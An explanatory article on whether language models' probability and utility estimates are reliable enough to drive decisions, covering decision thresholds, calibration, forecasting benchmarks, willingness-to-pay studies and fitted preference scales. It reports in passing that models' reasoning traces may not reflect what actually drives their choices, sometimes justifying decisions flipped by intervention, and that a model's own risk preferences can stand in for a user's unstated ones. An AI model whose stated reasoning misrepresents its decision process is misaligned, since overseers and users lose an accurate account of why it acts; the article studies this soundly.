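# The reliability of language models' numerical utility estimates in decisions

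## What utility estimates are and how decisions use them

A utility estimate is a number for how good or bad an outcome is. People and programs now ask language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, for these estimates. For example, they might ask how much a traveller would pay for a nonstop flight, or how much worse it is to miss a heart defect than to order an unnecessary scan. They also ask for probabilities. Combining a probability with a utility can settle a choice, so poor estimates may lead to poor choices. Probabilities are easier to check than utilities. A rain forecast can be compared with the next day's weather, but no later event will show that missing the defect was ten times as bad as the scan rather than five.

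Decision theory, the study of how beliefs and values ought to combine in a choice, gives each number its job. A probability runs from 0 to 1 and measures how likely an event is. A utility measures how desirable an outcome is to someone, and a cost is a utility with its sign reversed. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability:

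$$EU(a) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\,U(a,\theta)$$

Here $a$ is the action and $\theta$ ranges over the possible states of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) summarizes the orthodox rule as preferring the option with the greatest expected value, as judged by the person choosing. Suppose a farmer can plant avocados, which have a utility of 100 in a mild year and 0 after a frost, or pears, which have a utility of 70 either way. At a 20% chance of frost, the avocados have an expected utility of 80, so the rule favors them. At 40%, their expected utility falls to 60, so the rule favors the pears.

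### What the numbers on a utility scale mean

Comparing gambles requires cardinal information about their outcomes, which includes how much better one outcome is than another as well as how they rank. A ranking alone is ordinal information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two gambles, one offering even odds of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and the other even odds of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the numbers represent only a ranking, the 5 can be relabelled as a 10, and the second gamble then has the higher average, 5 against 3.

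Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed a way to measure those distances. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. An interviewer offers them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two, and raises the chance of Cardiff until they no longer care which they get. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. Both scales represent the same preferences because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Only ratios of differences carry meaning, so on any such scale the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three quarters of the step from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

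When a model rates an outcome "7 out of 10", the rating alone is hard to interpret, because it doesn't show how bad a 0 is or whether the step from 7 to 8 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. Three ratings are more informative. Suppose a model rates Amsterdam 5, Bangkok 7 and Cardiff 9. If the ratings are cardinal, meaning that equal steps represent equal differences in utility, the model should be indifferent between Bangkok and a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff. An experimenter can check whether it is. Without a check of this kind, the ratings may only show the order in which the model ranks the outcomes.

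One way to fix the utility scale is to use money. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ask models for a person's willingness to pay, the highest price at which that person would still take an item. The unit is then the dollar, and the zero is buying nothing, although the researchers set that zero in their analysis and don't state it in the prompt. Even a scale with a fixed unit and zero applies to only one person. Two travellers who rank the options identically and give identical answers about lotteries might still differ in how much the outcomes matter to them, and their utilities would not show this difference.

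### The threshold for a yes-or-no decision

Many practical decisions come down to acting or holding back: order the scan or don't, block the payment or let it through. Two errors are possible. Acting when the event is absent is a false alarm, with cost $c_{FP}$ (for "false positive"). Holding when the event is present is a miss, with cost $c_{FN}$ ("false negative"). Both costs count how much worse the error is than the right action would have been in the same state. If the event has probability $p$, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ and holding has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. Acting is at least as good when the first amount doesn't exceed the second, and solving for $p$ gives the decision threshold:

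$$\text{act when}\quad p \;\ge\; \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general version of this rule for machine learning. The rule appeared earlier in medicine, where *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces it to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. Their formula for the probability above which a doctor should treat is $1/(1+B/H)$, where $B$ is the benefit of treating the sick and $H$ is the harm of treating the healthy. This is the same expression, with $B$ as the loss from a miss and $H$ as the loss from a false alarm.

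Suppose the loss from a needless scan is 1 and the loss from a missed heart defect is 10. Scanning is then the better choice when the probability of a defect exceeds 1/11, or 0.091. If a model reports a probability of 0.12, the expected loss is 0.88 × 1 = 0.88 from scanning and 0.12 × 10 = 1.20 from not scanning, so the right decision is to scan, even though the patient is probably fine. Elkan gives the similar example of a large credit card payment that a bank may rationally refuse although it is most likely legitimate. If the reported loss from a missed defect falls from 10 to 5, the threshold rises to 1/6, or 0.167, and the expected loss from not scanning drops to 0.60. The right decision is then not to scan, although the probability is still 0.12.

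Only the ratio of the two losses matters here, because the unit of utility is arbitrary. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave their models the case of a student who might drop out, with a loss of 100 for needless support and 1,000 for failing to intervene. The threshold for intervening is again a probability of 0.091.

An error in a number therefore matters only if it moves the case across the threshold. At a probability of 0.12, the two actions break even when a miss is about 7.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If the right ratio is 10, a model that reports 100 still makes the right decision for this patient despite being off by a factor of ten, while a model that reports 7 makes the wrong one despite being much closer. Likewise, a reported probability of 0.12 still leads to the right decision, a scan, if the true probability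 is 0.60, but it leads to a scan that shouldn't happen if the true probability is 0.08. The harm from that mistake is small because it grows with the distance between the true probability and the threshold. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 10, the scan has an expected loss of 0.92, against 0.80 for holding.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* that large errors in a model's probabilities can lead to only small losses of utility in decisions. They trained a small language model to predict what happens when a simulated robot arm pushes a cube. Further training on comparisons between outcomes then moved 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability onto outcomes that none of the simulated runs for that situation had produced. With the threshold they had set beforehand, the resulting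 loss was about 3 points of utility per decision. When they left out the physically impossible outcomes, about 29 percentage points of probability were still misplaced, but the average loss of utility fell below 1 point.

An error in a cost affects more patients than an error in one patient's probability, because it moves the threshold for everyone. If a hospital's software takes the cost of a miss from a model once and reuses it, and the model gives 5 when the right value is 10, every patient with a probability between 0.091 and 0.167 goes without a scan they should have had. Costs also change how systems compare. *UtilityBench* (2026) tested 20 language models on questions where a wrong answer costs more in some cases than in others and the model may decline to answer. Models with similar accuracy differed substantially in the utility they achieved.

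The threshold formula also assumes that the probability and the utilities are independent, so a miss is equally bad however likely it is. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, point out that this assumption often fails in medicine. When doctors define a disease by the event the treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot, the risk of that event enters both the probability and the utility, so the calculation counts it twice. A language model could cause the same double counting. If asked how bad a missed defect would be, it might give a low figure partly because the defect is unlikely, and the formula would then discount the harm for that low probability again.

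### Three routes from a number to a choice

In some systems, software outside the model collects the numbers and computes the choice itself, as in the *DeLLMa* framework of Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) and in two later systems, LISTEN and LILO. Here the number has a causal role by construction, meaning that changing it, with all else fixed, changes the choice. Replace the 10 by a 5 in the example above and the program stops ordering the scan. (Replace it by an 8 and nothing happens, but that is the arithmetic at work.)

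More often there is no such program. The model writes a probability and perhaps a cost in its reasoning trace, the text it produces before its final answer, and then names a choice. No rule forces the choice to follow from these estimates, though the text can look exactly like the calculation. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that a reported probability may be an isolated piece of text with no connection to anything else the model outputs.

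There is some evidence that models can make a choice before they write out their reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models deciding whether to call a tool (an external program). A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations could predict the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered those activations to push the decision the other way, behaviour flipped in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the reasoning trace often went on to justify the flipped decision. The study tested tool calls, not trade-offs between costs, so it doesn't show that a cost written in a trace has no effect on the decision. It does mean that finding out whether a number in a trace affects the decision takes an experiment.

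Researchers can also infer utilities from a model's choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked four models for the probability of a disease in one prompt and for a diagnostic decision in another, then computed the weights on possible outcomes that best explained the decisions. Economists call a trade-off inferred this way a revealed preference. The model never states this fitted utility, and the estimate depends on what the researchers take the model's beliefs to be. If a model orders a scan when it believes the probability of disease is 0.12, it must weigh a miss at least 7.3 times as heavily as a false alarm. If it actually believed the probability was 0.30, any ratio above 2.3 would explain the same decision. Observing many decisions narrows the range, but can only determine the ratios between the weights.

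Fitted and reported numbers can differ widely. In that study, the general cost ratios that the models reported accounted for 24 to 58% of their decisions, while the fitted costs accounted for 61 to 82%. Part of this gap arises because the researchers chose the fitted costs to match those decisions. Still, a reported cost that accounts for only a quarter of a model's decisions is a poor guide to how the model decides.

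### The model's own preferences and the user's

When an assistant picks a hotel and values a sea view at 40 dollars, the figure might describe the model's own preferences or its estimate of what the user wants. The model's own preferences are the pattern in what it chooses when nobody else's wishes settle the matter, and the term implies nothing about feelings. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) measures them by having a model repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete, then fitting a utility to each task from those choices. To get estimates of what a user wants, Ford and colleagues give the model a written description of a person's tastes and ask what that person would pay. In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and Gray (2026) have a model infer an investor's preferences through conversation and base recommendations on them.

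An estimate of a user's utility can be wrong because the user can disagree with it. No one outside the model has the same authority over an estimate of the model's own utility, so we can check little more than whether that estimate is coherent and whether it predicts what the model does.

In practice, a model's estimates of a user's utilities are hard to separate from the model's own preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates models' risk aversion from the choices they make when they must answer without reasoning, and the estimates differ by nearly a factor of four across model families. This difference matters when instructions are incomplete. If an investor asks a model to allocate some savings without saying how much risk is acceptable, the allocation will reflect the model's own risk aversion. Similarly, a number that the model presents as the user's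 may be its own default, and nobody could tell from a single answer.

### Four tests of a number

"Reliable" can mean at least four things here, and each has its own test.

- Accuracy: does the number match something outside the model? For probabilities this includes calibration, where events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. For a user's utilities, the comparison is with the user's own valuations.
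- Mutual consistency: do the answers to different questions fit on one scale?
- Stability under rewording: does the number stay put when only the framing changes, that is, the wording or presentation of the same decision problem?
- Causal role: does changing the number change the choice?

Passing one of these tests is weak evidence of passing the others. Suppose a guest values two hotel rooms at 100 and 150 dollars. A model reports 200 and 300, and when asked directly how much more the better room is worth, it answers 100. Its answers are consistent with each other, but each is double the correct value. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their own audit could not detect a consistent set of values that the person would reject. Stability is even easier to achieve, since a model that rates every outcome 7 gives the same ratings however the question is worded.

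Accuracy on average doesn't guarantee stability either. If the true probability of the heart defect is 0.12, and a model reports 0.08 under one wording of the prompt and 0.16 under another, its average is exactly right. But with a threshold of 0.091 for ordering a scan, the patient gets one only under the second wording.

Whether a number affects a decision is a separate question from whether the number is accurate. A program that relies on a false cost of 5 lets that number fully determine its choice, which is why the error does harm. A model may also report the correct probability of 0.12, be given costs of 1 and 10, and still decline the scan that these numbers favor. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues found that when six small models had to answer without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability reported in the same response. Such a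 contradiction doesn't prove that the number has no causal role, since it may influence the decision without settling it. Agreement doesn't prove that it has one either, because the number and the choice may both come from some earlier step inside the model. Finding out whether the number affects the choice requires changing the number and seeing whether the choice changes.

Fitted utilities have the same problem. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) first measures how a model ranks different outcomes, then gives it a writing task and varies only which of those outcomes will follow if it succeeds. If the utilities worked as incentives, blind judges should rate the writing higher when success leads to an outcome the model ranks highly. The study reports a gap between measured utility and behaviour.

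Which of the four tests matters most depends on how the estimate is used. When outside software computes the choice from a model's estimates, they have a causal role by design, so the remaining tests are whether they are accurate, consistent with each other and stable under rewording. When someone reads a reasoning trace to find out why a model made a choice, causal role matters most, because even an accurate estimate doesn't explain the choice if the model would have chosen the same option without it.

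## Checking the numbers against outcomes and human valuations

Researchers can check a model's probabilities against what later happens. No later event can show whether a utility is correct, so they compare the model's utilities with how much people value the same outcomes.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model answers twenty questions and reports how likely each answer is to be right. It reports 90% on ten of them and gets seven right, and 60% on the other ten and gets six right. To measure calibration, researchers sort the answers into bins by reported probability, then compare the average probability in each bin with the share of correct answers. Here the gap is 20 percentage points in the 90% bin and zero in the 60% bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

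$$ECE=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\right|$$

With half the answers in each bin, it comes to 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

Measured calibration error depends on where the confidence bins begin and end. Suppose a model reports 62% confidence on ten questions and gets eight right, then reports 68% on ten more and gets five right. Its confidence is 18 points too low on the first group and 18 points too high on the second. A single bin from 60% to 70% combines the groups, so average confidence and accuracy are both 65% and the measured error is zero.

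The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each probability and what happened, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A 90% answer scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply. The twenty answers in the first example average 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 a model would get by reporting 50% every time. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

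Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If 12 of 100 patients have a heart defect, a model that reports 0.12 for every patient has an ECE of zero, but its forecasts don't distinguish patients with the defect from those without it. A better model reports 0.50 for 20 patients, 10 of whom have the defect, and 0.025 for the other 80, of whom 2 do. Its ECE is also zero. If a needless scan counts as a loss of 1 and a missed defect as a loss of 10, patients should be scanned when their probability of a defect is above 0.091. Under the first model, all 100 patients are scanned, for a total loss of 88. Under the better model, only 20 are scanned, and the total loss is 30, with 10 from needless scans and 20 from missed defects. The better model also has a lower Brier score, 0.070 compared with 0.106.

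### How well models know when they are right

According to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Kadavath and colleagues and Lin and colleagues found in 2022 that models could express calibrated confidence with suitable prompting, but Xiong and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was often too high.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models, released up to early 2026, to answer 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and to give the probability that each answer was right. Some questions had answers that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing among four options and reporting 25% every time gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103, about level with the 0.105 of a human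 volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation, scored 0.367.

These scores combine calibration with knowledge, because a model that knows more answers can justifiably report higher probabilities. The study's conclusion that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated is also weakly supported, because it rests on two models whose Brier scores match to three decimal places. The evidence for a gap between the best and worst models is much stronger.

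A model can be overconfident on average but underconfident on easy questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) used a preregistered analysis plan to test 11 models from 2025 or earlier on six sets of questions. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on difficult logic problems, but nearly all were underconfident on easy science questions. People show the same pattern, which arises whenever confidence changes too little with difficulty. A single correction that lowers every probability would therefore make the estimates for easy questions worse.

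Of the six sets, LifeEval comes closest to the probabilities used in decisions. It gives a model a person's sex and minimum age, then asks it to guess their age at death and estimate the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Michael and colleagues calculated the true probability from US government life tables, so they could check each estimate directly, without needing many outcomes to compute a frequency. For guesses within one year, the models estimated a 34% probability on average, while the true figure was under 10%. The five models marketed as reasoning models did much better over the whole set, with an average confidence of 53.5% against an actual 54.2%. The other six averaged 66.5% against 52.8%. The oldest of them, Claude Haiku 3, was almost as confident on the hardest questions as on the easiest.

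Many systems act on a model's answer only when its confidence is high, so errors at high confidence matter most. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on logical proofs and found that most severely overestimated their reliability at their highest confidence level. At that level, GPT-5.2 was off by less than 1 percentage point, Claude 4.5 Opus by 5, and Gemini 3.1 by 12. Good calibration is evidently possible, but it varies too much between models to assume it of an untested one.

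### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting questions are a harder test because nobody knows the answer when the model responds. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used questions from the prediction market Kalshi, 40% of which resolved to yes. A forecaster who reported 40% every time would get a Brier score of 0.24. Only Claude Opus 4.5 scored better, by about 6%. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting was the worst calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.395. The study concluded that extended reasoning raises confidence without raising accuracy to match.

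Systems built specifically for forecasting do far better. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots predict the same events. The bots are programs built around language models, and they typically search for news and combine several forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus scores the bots against the professionals as

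$$100\times\ln\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}\right)$$

where each $p$ is the probability a team gave to what actually happened. If the bots put 60% on it and the professionals 73%, the bots score about −20. That was their average per question in the second quarter of 2025. By spring 2026 it was −1.25, and for summer 2026 Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. A lead that small is like 60.2% against 60%, and it was well within the range of chance (p = 0.935).

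The summer result applies to a selected team of bots. When Wilson pooled all 274 bots, the score fell to −12.08, and four of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot. The score also measures accuracy relative to the professionals, so it isn't a direct test of calibration. Still, a badly miscalibrated team would have struggled to match the professionals, because confident mistakes lower this kind of score sharply.

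The tournament results on reasoning differ from those of the Kalshi study. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned, and the bot that reasoned more scored higher in every pair. These eight pairs are better evidence than the Kalshi study's one badly calibrated model, though they too share a single set of questions.

In July 2026 another comparison reached a similar result, but with a weaker human baseline. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, and the institute extrapolated from those. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the humans worked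 largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also accepts that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time. The Metaculus tournaments didn't need this extrapolation, because the professionals forecast the same events as the bots in the same season.

### Confidence when errors have different costs

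Calibration tests treat every wrong answer alike, although a wrong dose of medicine matters more than a wrong date in a quiz. *UtilityBench* gives each of its 15,000 questions its own penalty, $L$, for a wrong answer. Half of the questions have a correct answer, and the rest contain a false premise or lack necessary information, so the model should decline to answer them. A correct answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $L$ points, and refusing a question that has an answer loses 2.

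Language models also estimated how much harm a wrong answer to each question would do. The researchers showed them four questions at a time and asked where a wrong answer would do the most harm, and where the least, if an ordinary adult relied on it. At least two models judged each group, and more models judged it if the first ones disagreed. The researchers then turned these picks into one number per question using Bradley–Terry, a statistical method also used to rank chess players from their games. They set the median at 2, because people tend to weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. The numbers range from 0.07 to 104.7.

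To check the models' scores, researchers had 25 graduate students make the same kind of judgment on 1,500 of the questions. The students' ranking and the models' had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean an identical order. The agreement was not only due to obvious differences between subject areas. When the researchers shuffled the models' scores among questions from the same source, none of 9,999 shuffles matched the students' ranking as well as the original scores did.

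This supports the order of the costs more strongly than their size. If one question's cost is three times another's, that means roughly that judges would pick the first as more harmful three times out of four. The ratio measures how reliably judges agree, and they can agree completely about a small difference. Nearly everyone would call losing a wallet worse than losing an umbrella, so the method would put the two far apart even if the wallet held very little.

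The size matters because it sets the threshold for answering. For a question that has an answer, a model with probability $p$ of being right expects $p-(1-p)L$ from answering and −2 from refusing, so it should answer when

$$p\ge\frac{L-2}{1+L}$$

At the median penalty of 2 for a wrong answer, the confidence threshold is zero, so even a wild guess is better than a refusal. At a penalty of 10, the model should answer only if it is at least 73% sure, and at the highest penalty, only if it is at least 97% sure.

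*UtilityBench* scores a model by ranking its responses from most to least confident, keeping the top share and replacing the rest with refusals. It averages the resulting utility over every possible size of that share, then rescales the average so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 the best. In the main comparison, the ranking used only whether the model had answered or refused. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.82 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.73, although GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 62%. Gemini declined 92% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and avoided more of the serious errors.

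The researchers then ranked the responses by finer measures of confidence, using a sample of 3,000 questions. One was the confidence the model reported. Another was its token probabilities, the probabilities it assigned to each piece of text as it wrote the answer. They also tried self-consistency, the share of five repeated attempts that gave the most common answer. For the two small models on which they tried all three, the score changed by these amounts on a 100-point scale:

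| Measure used to rank responses | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported confidence | +5.6 | +6.2 |
| Token probabilities | +2.5 | +2.8 |
| Token probabilities, when the prompt also asks for confidence | +6.8 | +5.1 |
| Agreement across five attempts | −1.5 | −1.0 |

Self-reported confidence also helped the three larger models in the comparison. The gains were smaller when the prompt reminded the model that it could refuse, probably because the refusals then provided some of the same information. Agreement across attempts may perform poorly because a model can repeat the same mistake in all five attempts.

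A reported probability contains information about which answers to trust, but the test uses it only to rank responses. A model that reported 99% for its right answers and 98% for its wrong ones would get a perfect score, even though the 73% threshold would accept all of them. Using a threshold also requires the probabilities to be calibrated.

The models had more difficulty weighing risks unaided. When the researchers told four models to consider the risk of each question before answering, three scored lower than when they were simply reminded that they could refuse. The results also depend on the utilities the researchers chose. The ranking of the 20 models barely changes while the penalty for an unnecessary refusal is between 0.5 and 4, but it changes substantially from 16 upwards, where the penalty is high enough to favor models that attempt more questions.

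### Human valuations in place of outcomes

The nearest thing to an outcome for checking a utility estimate is a human valuation, which is the price a person would pay, the trade they would accept, or the option they choose. Human valuations are a weaker standard than outcomes because two people can know the same facts about a hotel room and value it differently without either being mistaken. A gap between a model's number and a human average is therefore an error only if the model was supposed to estimate that average.

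Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, compared models with hotel guests. They told each model that it made all decisions for a user, and had it choose one room from each of 240 pairs. The rooms differed in price, from 1,600 to 3,200 Hong Kong dollars a night, and in six other features. Masiero and colleagues had used the same features in 2015 to estimate what guests of a Hong Kong hotel would pay.

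To turn choices into prices, the researchers fitted a logit model. It assumes that the utility of a room is a weighted sum of its features plus random noise, so that the probability of choosing room A over room B depends on the difference between their sums:

$$P(A)=\frac{e^{V_A}}{e^{V_A}+e^{V_B}},\qquad V=\alpha+\sum_k \beta_k x_k$$

The constant $\alpha$ captures any preference for a room because of its position in the prompt. Software finds the weights $\beta_k$ that make the observed choices most likely. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight on price gives the willingness to pay:

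$$WTP_k=-\frac{\beta_k}{\beta_{\text{price}}}$$

For example, if a harbour view adds 0.6 to utility and each extra dollar of price subtracts 0.002, the view is worth 300 dollars. These utilities are fitted to the language model's choices, since it only answers "A" or "B".

With no information about the user, the choices implied these values, in Hong Kong dollars per night:

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
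|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each higher floor | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Smartphone for guests | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

Every weight has a sensible sign, and Gemini's values for the minibar and the smartphone are close to the guests'. The errors elsewhere are large enough to change bookings. At a surcharge of $600 each, all three models would buy club access but not a view, while the average guest would do the opposite.

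Part of the excess for the club seems to come from its description, which mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. Without those details, Llama's value fell from $1,874 to $864. Some figures are also unstable. When Reusens and colleagues swapped the order of the rooms, GPT-4o's value for the view rose from $116 to $365 and Llama's fell from $511 to $193.

The method failed for four smaller models that the researchers also tried. These models often picked whichever room came first or behaved as though they preferred higher prices. Llama 3.2 3B always took the first option, so its choices can't be used to estimate what a view is worth. When a model seems to prefer higher prices, its price weight has the wrong sign, and dividing by that weight gives a meaningless value. The researchers left these four models out of their results, so the table shows only models whose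 choices resemble a trade-off.

Larger models failed when they followed a rigid rule. When told that the user was a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time. The student may want that, but these choices don't show whether the student would pay a few dollars more for free cancellation. When the user was a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini's implied value for club access was 92,562 dollars a night, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. The formula produces such figures when price hardly affects the choice, because it then divides by a number close to zero. After the researchers added three examples in which the business traveller had chosen the more expensive room, Gemini seemed to prefer higher prices.

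Even without a human benchmark, disagreement between models can show that some of them are wrong. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) asked five models how much money would compensate people in different countries for waiting an extra hour. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 gave values from under 1 to 25 US dollars, depending on the country. The other three mostly stayed below 10 dollars, even for rich countries, so the five can't all be close to what people there would accept. Some models' values also varied so much between responses that the paper warns against treating the pattern as definitive.

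### Health states and the average person

Medicine has the most developed human valuations. In a time trade-off interview, a person compares living for ten years in some state of health with living a shorter life in full health. The interviewer changes the length of the shorter life until the person has no preference. Dividing that length by ten gives the state's utility, so a person who settles on seven healthy years gives it 0.7. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers* used this method to value life with a rare skin disease. In *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017) combined such interviews with choices between health states. They used answers from 996 members of the English public to produce values for 3,125 states.

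Health-state utilities from patients or the public would make a good benchmark for language models, but as of December 2026 there appears to be no published study that compares the models' estimates with them. The size of the error is therefore unknown, and it could greatly affect treatment decisions. If people give a state 0.6, curing it for ten years is worth four years of full health. If a model's estimate is 0.8, the same cure is worth only two years, and a doctor using that figure would require a higher probability of disease before treating. A comparison would also need some unpublished valuations, because a model could have memorized published ones during training.

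A close match would not show whether the model can value health for a particular patient. *The Relative Impacts of Disease on Health Status and Capability Wellbeing* explains that health authorities such as Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence deliberately use average values from the general public rather than from people who live with the condition. Averages make sense for decisions about a whole population, but a patient choosing between two treatments needs their own values.

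A model that reports the average valuation for every hotel guest can fail in the same way as one that reports a 12% risk for every heart patient. The guests' average of 771 dollars for a harbour view would be the same if half of them would pay 1,500 dollars and the other half 42. A model that reports 771 dollars for everyone would then match the human benchmark exactly but be wrong by 729 dollars about each guest. If the view cost 500 dollars extra, the model would book it for all of them, including the half who value it at only 42 dollars.

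Describing the user to the model doesn't reliably solve this. In the 2015 survey, business travellers valued club access at $513 and leisure travellers at $411. GPT-4o's answers implied values of $12,730 for the business traveller and $160 for the student. Some exaggeration is to be expected, because the descriptions were more extreme than the survey's groups, with one user having an unlimited budget and the other almost none. But $12,730 is four times the price of the most expensive room, which is hard to defend for any guest. To find out whether a model can estimate one person's utilities, researchers would have to collect that person's valuations, withhold some from the model, and see how closely it predicts them.

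## Whether a model's pairwise choices fit one utility scale

A model's preferences have no outside standard to match, so researchers check whether its choices are consistent with one another. They offer it two outcomes at a time, record which one it picks, and look for a single set of utilities that explains all the picks. Such a set can exist only if the choices are transitive, meaning that if the model prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Suppose it picks a kayak over a horse, a horse over a parrot, and a parrot over a kayak. No three numbers can describe these choices, because the kayak's utility would have to be both higher and lower than the parrot's.

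### How choices become a scale

Models often give different answers to the same question, so researchers repeat each comparison and record how often each outcome wins. The Thurstonian model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced in 1927, turns those frequencies into utilities. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one comparison to the next, following a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Whichever outcome has the higher utility on a given occasion wins. The probability that $x$ beats $y$ is then

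$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the kayak's mean is one unit above the horse's and both variances are 1, the formula gives $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2})$, or about 76%. If the parrot also has a variance of 1 and sits one unit below the horse, the kayak is two units above the parrot and should beat it about 92% of the time.

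The 92% is a prediction that can be wrong. To test such predictions, researchers fit the means and variances to some of the comparisons and check how well the fitted model predicts the others. Doubling every mean and every $\sigma$ leaves the predictions unchanged, so the distance between two outcomes is meaningful only relative to the noise in the choices.

### Fitting a scale to 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this method to 500 short descriptions of events. Some events were gifts to the model, such as a kayak or $500,000, and others affected the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid that devastates Earth. The researchers presented two descriptions at a time as observations about the state of the world, asked the model which implied state it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They tested five proprietary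 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and open models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The main text gives the number of open models as 18, but an appendix lists 28.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so the researchers used a program that concentrated on outcomes that seemed close in utility and that it had not yet compared often. In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because some models favor whichever option is labeled "A".

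Larger models chose more consistently, and a single utility scale predicted their choices more accurately. They also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. For the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

Newer models show the same pattern. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* repeated the procedure on seven models from 2025 and 2026, fitting separate scales for religions, animals, countries and policies. The 28 scales predicted between 88.9% and 100% of the choices held back for testing, with an average of 94.4%. The models' writing didn't track these utilities, so a scale can fit a model's choices well and still be only weakly linked to its behavior.

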